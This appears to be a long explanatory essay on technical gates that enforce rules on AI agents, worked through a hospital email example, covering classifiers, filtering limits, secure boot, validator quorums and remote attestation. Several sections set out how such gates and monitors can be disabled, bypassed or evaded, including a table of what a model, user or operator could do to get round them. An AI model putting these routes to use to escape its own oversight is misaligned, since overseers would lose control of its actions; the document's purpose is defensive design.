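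The hospital could use the same automaton with "reads a patient file" and "sends outside" as the two events. The automaton needs only one bit of memory, even though its decision depends on earlier events. Basin and colleagues (2012) confirm that access rules based on history are enforceable.

The hard part is defining the events. A program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", in Schneider's phrase. If the hospital's definition of "sends outside" covers email but omits calendar invitations, which can also carry attachments, the automaton will enforce the rule as written but miss a disclosure made through an invitation.

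### What editing adds

Halting an agent to stop one email is drastic. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress a single action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. Such monitors can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties.

In the disclosure register example, suppose the agent usually sends an email first and makes the register entry a minute later. A halting gate with the stricter rule would stop the agent at the email, even though the complete run would have been acceptable. An editing gate can hold the email until the entry appears, or write the entry itself, so that an outside observer sees an entry for every disclosure.

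This works only for actions that the gate can delay or perform, such as sending an email or adding a register entry. The gate can't recall an email that has already been sent or give consent for a patient.

### Three kinds of rule on one email

Proposed rules for AI gates differ mainly in how much someone has to supply before the gate can apply them. The table shows an exact, a contextual and an evaluative rule applied to the clerk's email to the consultant.

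| Kind of rule | Example | What the gate needs | Who supplies it | The clerk's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | No attachments to outside domains | The recipient, the attachment field and a list of the hospital's domains | The agent's tool call and the mail administrators | Blocked |
| Contextual | Patient records leave only with consent | The patients' identities, a current consent register, and the recipient's identity and purpose | Staff who ask patients, the records office, the clerk, and the maker of the tool that finds names | Blocked unless all 400 patients have consented |
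| Evaluative | Do no harm | A working definition of harm, or many labelled examples | Whoever writes the guidelines and labels the examples | Depends on the examples |

The exact rule needs only a comparison. An engineer can list the cases, and the gate will give the same result every time. Any mistake comes from a mismatch between the rule and its purpose. This rule would also block a spreadsheet of monthly totals, which is all the clerk meant to send. It would allow the patients' records to go to a hospital address that automatically forwards its mail to a private account.

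No gate can correct such mistakes by itself. Sharma's design applies a grammar to the model's choice of words, and Sharma calls the correctness of that grammar a "trust dependency" because the gate won't enforce a constraint missing from it. The people who write the policies work outside the protected area where the gate runs and sign each policy with keys that never enter it. This separates the power to write rules from the power to run the gate, but it doesn't make mistakes in the rules less likely.

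Once the facts are available, the logic of the consent rule is equally exact:

allow the email only if, for every patient in the attachment, the register holds a current consent that covers this recipient and this purpose

Nearly all the facts are outside the email, however. Someone has to ask the patients, enter their answers and record any withdrawals. A tool has to match each row of the spreadsheet to the right person, even when two patients have the same name. The clerk has to state the purpose, and the gate can't check whether the statement is true. If any of these inputs is wrong, the gate will make a wrong decision even when it works as designed.

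Sharma makes a similar point about an older mode of the design, in which a separate program turns the model's free text into fields. For example, it splits an order for a cancer drug into an action, a drug name, a dose and a route. The safety guarantee holds only if the program extracts these fields correctly, and the formal verification doesn't cover the extraction. The newer mode avoids extraction for drug orders by using a grammar to constrain the model's words directly. A grammar wouldn't help with consent, because the gate can't use it to determine whether a patient agreed.

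If a fact is missing, the gate can block the email or ask a person. People make errors too, especially when they are asked often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but the company also found that people gradually stop paying close attention. A records officer who had to confirm every outgoing email could do the same, so the hospital should have the gate ask only when the register is unclear.

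### "Do no harm"

An automaton needs a test that a computer can run on each step and that always returns yes or no. Nobody has written such a test for harm. Whether the clerk's email does harm may depend on later events, such as a thief getting into the consultant's account. Blocking the email would protect the patients' privacy, but it would endanger their health if the consultant needed the figures to spot a faulty heart valve. A duty to prevent harm also sometimes requires the hospital to act, and a gate that can only halt actions can't enforce that duty.

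A builder who still wants an evaluative rule has to replace the missing test with a learned classifier, a program trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Intel's misuse index, which has thresholds for "ethical expectations", could also use one. The Aegis design relies on an estimate too. It releases an action only if the action is found to comply with the policy and an uncertainty score is below a set limit. Otherwise, it locks down and issues a shutdown certificate. Mazzocchetti suggests statistical methods for the score. Aegis's cryptographic seal can prevent unnoticed changes to the policy, but it can't make the score accurate.

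A classifier run in hardware gives the same answers as it would in software, including the wrong ones. But hardware can make it harder to leave the classifier out. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap when the company's classifiers were not running on exchanges with contractors. A check fixed on the only path to the model could have prevented this gap, though it would not have corrected the classifiers' mistakes.

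### A classifier in use at Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one such system, its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language that allow, for instance, help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial examples and trained the classifiers on them.

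Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the current design, which has two stages. The cheap stage, a linear probe, screens all traffic. As a language model works out each token, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

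z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0, the probability is 50%, and if z is −5, it is about 0.7%. In training, the researchers averaged z over a window of consecutive tokens so that one token with an unusually high score would not get a whole answer flagged.

Exchanges that the probe flags go to a second stage, which uses more compute and combines the probe with a separate language model that reads the question and answer together. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because a flag triggers this second check rather than a refusal. An earlier two-stage version, without the probe, sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

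Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would add about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The previous system refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and added 23.7% to the computation. Cunningham and colleagues call the trial a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system records its decisions on real traffic without acting on them. In that case, 0.05% is the share of exchanges that the system would have refused.

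The hospital can't assume the same rate for its own gate. Questions about nerve agents are rare in ordinary traffic and differ sharply from most other questions. But patient details appear in much of a hospital's legitimate email, so a classifier for improper disclosures would have to make finer distinctions far more often.

The design also limits where the gate can sit. A probe needs the model's activations, which never reach a network card or a mail server. A hospital that rents its model would depend on the provider to run the probe, as it would with a grammar in the decoder. The probe's weights fit only one model, so the builder has to train new ones when the model changes.

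A refusal rate measures only one kind of error and leaves out the harmful content that the classifier misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both kinds in a different Anthropic system, which asks the model to assess each conversation after it has responded. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier presumably misses some harmful conversations too. Because the assessment comes after the response, the system is a monitor rather than a gate.

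A builder can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the score at which the classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it considers likely benign, to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, since a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects, but it shows how much a developer's caution can affect ordinary users. Anthropic again chose a wide margin in cybersecurity for the later Fable 5.1. Its cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

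Biology was the most difficult case because the same request can come from a drug company or a weapons programme. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5 and sent them to a less capable model, which in the theory's terms is an edit, not a halt. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from experts, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company expects some false positives to remain.

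If the company had etched the June classifier into a chip, in August the chip would still have been sending patients who asked about their lab results to the weaker model. A classifier gate in hardware should therefore have a fixed position but replaceable weights. Its security then depends partly on who controls the updates.

### The filtering theorem

Better training may reduce a classifier's errors, but there is also a mathematical limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a group that includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, study filters that stand outside a model and inspect its prompts or its answers. Their main theorem, put informally, is this:

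For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful output, and no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

The proof requires that the filter have no access to the model's internals while in use, although its builders may query the model beforehand. The filter must also let innocent prompts through with high probability, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. Finally, the proof requires that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles can be set quickly but take a fixed, larger amount of computation to solve, even with many machines working in parallel. Cryptographers have candidates, including some that may withstand quantum computers, but no proof that they are secure.

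The condition on speed is reasonable for most gates, since a hospital wouldn't want a filter that needs as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as capable as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter. They also prove versions that cover slower filters and need weaker cryptographic assumptions. If the model cooperates with a malicious user, for example through a shared secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time can separate the prompts. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which in theory covers every practical filter. They also prove that filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them can fail.

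For answers, the theorem is stronger in one way, because it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For every model, there are a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. The paper's everyday example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

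These proofs show only that there are cases where filters fail. The models in them are artificial, as is the measure of harm in the theorem about answers, and they don't show that a filter on Claude or on the hospital's agent must fail. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived but point out that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses become real ones. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

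If the cryptographic assumption holds, the theorem means that no vendor can truthfully guarantee that a fast external filter will recognise every harmful prompt for whatever model the customer connects to it. A patent claim to a circuit that blocks all unethical output from any AI system would need that guarantee.

The theorem does not cover filters that use the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probe, although this does not prove that the probe works. Imperfect filters can also be useful. Most important for a gate, Ball and colleagues note that output filters are "trivial to construct" where it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. Checking an email's recipient against a list of domains is such a case, and cryptographic puzzles do not make it harder.

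### The case for narrow rules

Gates are strongest at enforcing exact rules on actions. The check always finishes, and its result depends only on fields the gate can read. Such a rule, like the $50,000 limit on the purchasing agent, holds even if someone has deceived the model.

Schneider shows that several halting monitors working together enforce all their rules at once. A builder can therefore divide a complicated policy into parts small enough to analyse and place each one where the information it needs is available. For example, the mail server could check recipients while the database limits how many records one query returns.

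The hospital can go further and redesign the action so that an exact rule is enough. The clerk wanted to send monthly cardiology figures, which don't require an open-ended email. The hospital could give the agent a form with a dozen boxes for totals and none for names or diagnoses, and block it from writing to outside addresses in any other way. The gate would check that each box contains a whole number, that the recipient is on the approved list and that nobody has already sent this month's form. People would still have to judge which totals are safe to share, but they could do so once, without hurry, when they designed the form. This approach suits predictable, routine work, but would be of little use for an agent that has to answer whatever patients write in.

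Even good narrow rules can permit outputs that reveal private information when combined. Suppose one report gives 41 heart operations in March, and another gives 40 for patients under 90 that month. Neither contains a name, and each passes its check. Anyone who has both can subtract and learn that exactly one patient aged 90 or over had the operation, and someone who works in cardiology may be able to guess who it was.

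A gate can take earlier steps into account if the rule states what to count. The hospital could keep a running total of the patient records that have gone to each recipient:

new total = old total + records in this email

A gate that counts emails would block any email that took the total above the month's limit. The limit is a safety property, and enforcing it takes very little memory. Schneider notes that some safety properties need memory that grows without end, but expects real policies to need only modest amounts. But the count has to cover every agent and every route, or each gate will count only part of the total.

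A count would not catch the two reports on heart operations, because neither contains any records. To rule out such combinations exactly, the gate would have to work out everything a recipient could infer from all the messages so far, combined with what the recipient already knew. The hospital could instead permit only one breakdown of each figure. That rule is easy to enforce, but it would sometimes keep a useful report from a consultant with a good reason to ask for it.

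When nobody can say in advance what to count, the only option left is to look for patterns across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one such system, which entered public beta in November 2026. It flags misuse of Claude that customers' users have spread over many requests, while the conversation data stays in the customers' own cloud accounts. A pattern becomes visible only after some of its steps have happened, so a hospital with such a system might stop the tenth email in a series, but the first few would already have reached the consultant.

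## Whether a software change can disable or avoid the gate

Suppose the hospital's gate correctly enforces a narrow rule that no attachment may go to an outside address. Someone who still wants to send the spreadsheet out can try to replace the gate's program, change its settings, or use a machine that has no gate. If those attempts fail, they can try to get a harmful change approved, because someone must be authorized to update the gate. A reviewer can check these routes in the same order.

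### Can someone replace the gate's code?

On an ordinary server, a gate is a file that an administrator can overwrite. Secure boot protects the software that starts a machine from this kind of replacement. Beginning with the root of trust in the hardware, each program checks the next one's digital signature before starting it.

To sign firmware, the maker computes its hash and uses a private key to produce a signature for that hash. The chip later recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. This check fails if the firmware has been altered. But an attacker could sign the altered firmware with a different private key and supply the matching public key, so the chip must also compare the public key, or a hash of it, with a value fixed in its hardware.

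The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives the sequence for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs:

1. When the power comes on, a small security processor inside the GPU starts from read-only memory, independently of the server's main processor.
2. The driver on the server sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
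3. The security processor checks these and starts the firmware if they are valid.
4. That firmware checks and starts the GPU's main control program.

As Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. The server's main processor has a separate chain of checks. The motherboard uses stored certificates to check the program that loads the operating system, and the machine stops if the signature is missing or its certificate has been revoked. The operating system's kernel later checks the drivers, but a driver that fails may stay off while the rest of the machine starts normally. If the gate is in that driver, the builder has to make sure the agent cannot run without it.

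Measured boot records what started but does not block anything by itself. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside data-centre chips, combines it with secure boot. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, each program fetches the next one, checks its signature, stores its hash and only then runs it. The hash is stored first because a malicious program that was already running could record a false one for itself. Caliptra's read-only code can hold at most eight of these hashes before the main Caliptra firmware starts. If the chip produces more, it has to disable attestation until the next full restart, so that it never signs an incomplete record.

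Caliptra also builds the measurements into its keys. In simplified form, each stage computes a secret for the next one with HMAC, a hash function that takes a key:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next program)

The next program receives the new secret but not the old one. Altering the gate's firmware would change its hash, and with it the secret and any signing key made from that secret. The altered gate would have to get past the signature check to run, and even then it could not sign as the approved version.

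An administrator could also reinstall an older version of the gate, with a bug that has since been fixed, because its signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a version number in protected memory and refusing firmware with a lower number. Many chips store the number in fuses, which the chip can burn but not restore, so the number can only increase. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's source code reserves 128 fuse bits for the number and one bit that turns the version check off. A buyer should ask how the manufacturer has set that bit.

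Vendors' wording on rollback can be vague. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a return from version 1.8.0 of its Hopper server firmware to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". This could mean that the hardware blocks the older version, as a gate would require, or only that NVIDIA won't help a customer who installs it.

These protections also limit who can build a gate in firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that changes to accelerator firmware would probably need substantial help from the chip's designer, who holds the signing key. Neither a hospital nor a start-up that has patented a permit check can add one to NVIDIA's firmware unless NVIDIA agrees to sign it. Other firms make some of the components on an accelerator board, so the maker of a network controller, for instance, could sign firmware that includes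 a check for that component.

Petrie and Aarne note that attackers with physical access can also defeat secure boot on some devices. NVIDIA says its confidential mode is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

A check in a driver is much weaker than one in firmware, because the driver is part of the operating system, which the administrator chooses. The administrator can usually turn off driver signature checks, or add a certificate to the trusted list and sign a modified driver with it. Nova-core, the driver that the Linux kernel documentation covers, is open source, so an administrator who found a permit check in it could delete the check and compile the rest. The GPU would still verify its own firmware, and every signature on the chip would be valid, but no code would check for a permit before the doorbell write.

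A chipmaker could make the GPU reject any driver without a valid signature. NVIDIA tried a version of this in 2021 to enforce a rule unrelated to ethics.

### The mining limiter

Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that drivers for NVIDIA's new RTX 3060 graphics card would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halve its speed. Miners were then buying graphics cards faster than shops could stock them, and NVIDIA also launched a separate line of processors for them. A miner who owned the card and administered the computer had a strong incentive to remove the limit, which made miners the most difficult kind of operator to restrain.

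NVIDIA described the protection for its mining limiter as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. The card would accept only drivers signed by NVIDIA, and at first all of those drivers contained the limiter.

In March 2021, within weeks of the launch, NVIDIA released a test driver, version 470.05, that allowed full-speed mining. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the company blamed internal development code included by mistake. The signature check worked as designed, and the card accepted the driver because it was a genuine NVIDIA release.

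NVIDIA removed the driver from its site but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. The driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected Windows miners to be able to use it indefinitely. An unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day. The damage was partial because the driver was for Windows and large mining operations preferred Linux. Some other checks still worked, such as one on the width of the card's connection to the computer.

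Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that NVIDIA restored the limit in a later driver, 466.27. That did little to stop miners who had kept the earlier driver, since they had no reason to install an update that would halve their income. Rollback protection has the same weakness, because it blocks old versions only after an update raises the number stored in the hardware, and an owner can avoid that update.

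An expiry date would have worked better here, because the card would eventually have needed a newer driver. But it also stops an honest customer's machine if the maker goes out of business or its update server fails. A hospital might accept that risk for an agent that sends email but not for one that controls an infusion pump.

NVIDIA eventually removed the limit itself, in driver 522.25. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* tested a faster card, the RTX 3080 Ti, on a closely related cryptocurrency before and after the change. The rate rose from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes a second. The chip could already run at the higher speed, and only software had limited it.

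A gate's vendor will also have test builds with the check turned off, because engineers need them. The hospital should ask whether the vendor signs those builds with the same key it uses for its products. If the vendor uses a separate test key that customers' machines reject, a test build released by accident won't run on them.

### Can someone change the settings or the policy?

Genuine, up-to-date firmware can still fail to enforce the gate if it reads its settings from somewhere less protected. The Linux kernel documentation describes an interface to NVIDIA's security processor that changes a GPU's configuration without a firmware update. The settings, called knobs, include the confidential computing mode. Each has one value for the current session and another that takes effect at the next start. Someone with permission to write to that interface could presumably turn the mode off for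 the next session without causing any signature check to fail.

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards institute NIST, asks makers to protect a platform from unauthorised changes, detect those that happen and recover from them. According to the trade publication TechTarget, the guidelines call for protecting configuration settings and policies as well as code. Caliptra follows the same principle. It uses the chip's security state, along with the hash of the code, to derive its keys, so a chip with its debugging functions unlocked can't sign as if they were locked.

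A small robot experiment shows how much can depend on one setting. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) gave a robot a set of ethical rules and then changed a single line of its code. They used two Nao robots, humanoids 60 centimetres tall, in an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. Two marked positions served as buttons; the correct one earned a reward and the other brought a penalty. The blue robot knew which button was correct, while the red robot stood in for a human who did not.

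About once a second, the blue robot considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either one. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming that the "human" would follow its advice. It then scored the result for each of them with this formula:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between that robot's final position and the wrong button. A robot that ends up at the wrong button has d = 0 and scores about 0.08. If the correct button is a metre away, a robot that ends up there scores almost 1. The last step combined the two scores into a total, and the blue robot chose the action with the highest total. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that step:

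| Version | Total score | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's score | Pointed to the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | its own score | Walked to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the correct one |

In the aggressive version, the minus sign turns 0.08 and 1 into −0.08 and −1, so the action that leaves the human at the wrong button now has the highest total. Everything else stays the same, including the code that works out where the human is going.

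The experiment was simple, and the two researchers had full access to the robot's code, so it doesn't show how hard such access is to get. If the changed line were part of signed firmware, secure boot would reject the modified firmware. But if the robot read the scoring rule from an unsigned settings file, someone could change the rule without invalidating the firmware's signature, and the robot would mislead people.

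The study's larger point is that a machine has to understand what would hurt someone in order to prevent it, and that the same understanding helps a machine trying to cause harm. The hospital's gate has this problem too, because an attacker who could reverse one condition in its tool for finding patient records would have a program that searches outgoing files for names and diagnoses and forwards only those.

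Vanderelst and Winfield consider having each robot authenticate its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that the solution has to come from law and regulation. Winfield later doubted, in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* on Robohub, whether safety-critical machines such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all, because someone unscrupulous might tamper with them.

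The remedies are more promising for a gate with a plain list of rules. The builder can put the policy inside the signed firmware, but each new contract with a consultant then requires a new firmware release. A separate policy file with its own signature is easier to maintain. The gate has to check that signature whenever it loads the file, and it needs rollback protection for the policy as well as for the code. Without rollback protection for the policy, an administrator could restore last year's list of approved recipients, which has a valid signature and might still include a consultant who has since left.

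The builder should also decide what the gate does if the policy file is missing. If the gate treats a missing file as an empty list, deleting a list of forbidden addresses permits everything, while deleting a list of permitted addresses blocks everything, so the gate fails closed.

### Can the work go elsewhere?

A gate restricts only the machine it is on. The clerk could copy the spreadsheet to a laptop and send it from a private account without AI. Someone who wanted an agent's help could download a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers produced by training) and run it on a computer without a gate. Neither method would require a change to the hospital's server or leave a record in its log.

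Requiring gates in all new chips would close this route only slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs could take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker starts work. A model that writes office email needs far less computing power than the most advanced models, so older chips would remain good enough for it for much longer.

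Adding security hardware to existing accelerators would be faster, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an added part may be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip than a built-in one. Someone could also divert some of the chips before the part is added.

A builder has more control if the gate holds something that the work requires. An ordinary checkpoint only returns an answer, such as "deny", which other software has to enforce. If a mail program ignores the answer, the email still goes out. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, an individual's proposal on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, would instead give the gate a decryption key, a signing key or a release token. Software that skipped the gate would then lack the key or token it needed.

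How much this helps depends on what the gate holds. Suppose the company that supplies the hospital's model encrypts the weights and releases the key only to servers that run the gate. A copy of the encrypted file then wouldn't run on a laptop. NVIDIA promotes a similar use of its H100 chip in the presentation *Confidential Computing*, saying that model makers can require their products to run only on GPUs in confidential mode. Encryption works only as long as nobody has an unencrypted copy, so it can't work for a model that anyone can already download.

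The gate could instead hold the key to the patient database and decrypt only the records that a task needs. An agent with permission to read ten patients' files could then no longer leak four hundred. It could still leak those ten, because the gate can't take back their contents once they are in the agent's memory.

A signing key is useful only if the recipient requires a signature. A bank can refuse any payment order that the hospital's gate has not signed, including one sent from an ungated laptop. The consultant's email provider has no such rule and would accept the spreadsheet from the clerk's private account.

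This difference is a problem for a second proposal on the same site, Futurium's *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*. It divides an AI system into a "compute plane", which runs the model and may be on untrusted hardware, and an "authority plane", which holds the keys and decides what to release. A European authority could then keep the keys in Europe while the model ran abroad. According to the proposal, if the check fails, the output never takes effect in the outside world.

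However, the proposal accepts that an output may exist inside the compute plane before anyone approves it, and whoever controls that hardware can read it there. For a payment, this hardly matters, because the bank has not yet accepted the order. For patient records or instructions for a cyberattack, the harm comes from someone reading the text. To protect these, the model would have to run inside a TEE that encrypted its output before anyone could read it, and only the gate could have the key. The design would then depend on that TEE, so the compute plane could no longer be fully untrusted.

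### Who can sign a legitimate change?

The hospital needs to fix bugs and change its rules, so someone must hold a key that authorizes changes to the gate. Anyone who steals that key, or persuades its holder to misuse it, can switch off the gate without breaking any of the protections described so far.

Requiring two signatures on firmware is safer than requiring one. Caliptra's firmware must be signed by both the chip's vendor and its owner. If the chip's fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, the chip won't start firmware that lacks either signature. The vendor then can't release a version that removes the gate without the owner's signature, as NVIDIA accidentally did with the mining limit, and the owner can't install a modified version without the vendor's. This helps a hospital that wants to protect its own gate, but not a regulator who distrusts the hospital, unless the regulator also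 holds one of the keys.

With more parties, designers usually require a quorum of signatures. Petrie and Aarne propose that a gate in an accelerator should accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have approved it. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, and updates that change the approval rules themselves should have the strictest requirement. Otherwise, a group allowed to change only minor settings might use an update to give itself more power.

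The number of signatures a change should need depends on what the signers decide. In Mazzocchetti's design, five software validators review changes to the Aegis gate's ethical settings, and any three can approve one. Call the validators A, B, C, D and E, and suppose that C is dishonest. One proposal for version 8 of the hospital's policy lets the consultant receive patient records, and another forbids it. A and B receive the first proposal and approve it in good faith, while D and E do the same with the second. An honest validator approves only one version 8, but C signs both, so both proposals get the three approvals they need.

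Each proposal now has three valid signatures. The hospital's two servers could load different policies, and each could show that a quorum had approved its version. The agent could send the spreadsheet from one server but not the other.

A larger quorum prevents this. Let n be the number of validators, q the number of signatures required and f the number of validators that may be dishonest. Two groups of q validators have 2q places between them, but there are only n validators to fill those places. The groups must therefore share at least 2q − n members. With three of five, that is 6 − 5 = 1, and the one shared member may be the dishonest one. To be sure that the groups share at least one honest validator, the overlap has to exceed the number of dishonest ones:

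2q − n ≥ f + 1

q ≥ (n + f + 1) / 2

With five validators, one of them dishonest, q must be at least (5 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 3.5, so four signatures are needed. Any two groups of four share at least three members, and at least two of those are honest and won't sign conflicting versions.

The honest validators must also be able to form a quorum when the dishonest ones refuse to sign, so q can't exceed n − f. Combining the two conditions gives n ≥ 3f + 1. Mazzocchetti uses the same limit to state that five validators can tolerate one fault, but three signatures are too few to guarantee that tolerance unless another mechanism, such as a shared log, stops two conflicting versions from both taking effect. Three signatures would be enough with four validators, since (4 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 3.

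The stricter quorum makes changes harder to pass. In a session that Mazzocchetti recorded, three of the five validators approved a decision and one withdrew from the case. Under a four-signature rule, that decision would have failed.

Not every approval needs such a large overlap. A permit for one email doesn't conflict with a permit for another, so two of three signatures are still enough if at most one signer is dishonest. When the signers choose between versions of the policy, the formula gives (3 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, so all three would have to sign, and one absent or uncooperative signer could block every change. Lee's granted patent leaves the number of signers and the quorum to whoever configures the gate, so the hospital has to work out the quorum itself.

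The formula takes f as given, but f can be much larger than it looks. Suppose each of five validators wrongly approves one harmful change in ten. If their mistakes are independent, at least four will approve the same harmful change only about once in 2,200 cases. If all five run the same program on the same information, they make the same mistakes, and one harmful change in ten passes even if all five signatures are required.

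Mazzocchetti runs each validator separately, which helps if an attacker breaks into one of them, but separate copies of a program still contain the same bugs. Mazzocchetti also acknowledges that validators could collude. Making the validators more independent would require different software from different teams, or key holders who report to different managers, since key holders from a single hospital department may all share the same opinion.

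The table applies these questions to the four parties a gate may face. It assumes that the gate is on the only route out of the server.

| Party | Gate in the application | Gate in the driver | Gate in signed firmware | Gate in fixed logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Can disable it if the agent's account can write to the gate's files | Can remove it only after gaining administrator rights | Cannot replace it, but might reach its settings with administrator rights | Cannot change it, but can send it misleading descriptions of an action |
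| The user | Can approve a request that the gate leaves to the user, or use another computer | Cannot change it without administrator rights, but can use another computer | Cannot change it, but can use another computer | Cannot change it, but can use another computer |
| The operator | Can stop or replace it, though a TEE can make a replacement detectable | Can load a driver without the check | Cannot forge a signature, but may change settings, install a signed release that lacks the check, or move the work | Cannot rewrite it, but may change a policy stored outside it or move the work |
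| The owner with physical access | Can do everything the operator can | Can do everything the operator can | Can also attack the chip physically or replace it | Can remove the part or use hardware without it |

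## How an outsider can verify that the gate ran

A health regulator that distrusts the hospital's managers can't rely on their word that the gate is on. It needs evidence they can't fake. When a vendor calls a gate "verifiable", the word can cover three different claims:

- Loading: the server started the approved gate code.
- Coverage: every output passed through that code.
- Correctness: the code does what its policy says.

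Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, only the coverage claim is false if an administrator runs a second copy of the agent without a gate. If the gate checks an email's "To" line but not its "Bcc" line, which lists hidden recipients, only the correctness claim is false. The table shows how far each tool supports each claim.

| Tool | Loading | Coverage | Correctness |
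|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Yes, if the auditor trusts the chipmaker | Only where the output needs a key that the attested code holds | No |
| Cryptographic proof that the check ran | Yes, for each output that comes with a proof | No, because other outputs may have no proof | Only that the agreed program ran as written |
| Re-running logged decisions | Indirectly, if the results match | No, because it misses unlogged outputs | Finds errors in the sample |
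| Comparing the mail server's records with the gate's | No | Yes, for email through that server | No |
| Formal proof of the gate's code | No | No | Yes, if the formal rule matches the intended one |

### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose the hospital runs its gate in a TEE, and a regulator's auditor wants to know which code is running there. The check has four steps.

1. The server records its software through measured boot. The hardware adds each program's hash to a register that software can't overwrite: new value = H(old value, hash of the program). A malicious program that starts later can add its own hash but can't erase the earlier ones.
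2. The auditor sends a fresh nonce. The hardware signs the register's value together with the nonce. This signed statement is called a quote, and the nonce shows that it isn't a recording of last month's.
3. The auditor checks the signature through a chain of certificates. The chipmaker's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the key in this particular chip. The auditor already has the public half of the root key and also checks whether the chipmaker has revoked any certificate in the chain.
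4. The auditor compares the measurements with the expected values.

For the last step, the auditor needs an expected hash that they can trust. If the hospital supplies both the program and the expected hash, a match shows only that the two are consistent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. The auditor can then read the source, build it and compute the hash independently. Compiling the program, building its container and packaging the TEE image must all be reproducible, or the final hashes will differ even when no one has tampered with the program. Without a reproducible build, the auditor can use tools that compare the finished program with its source, but this is slower and less certain.

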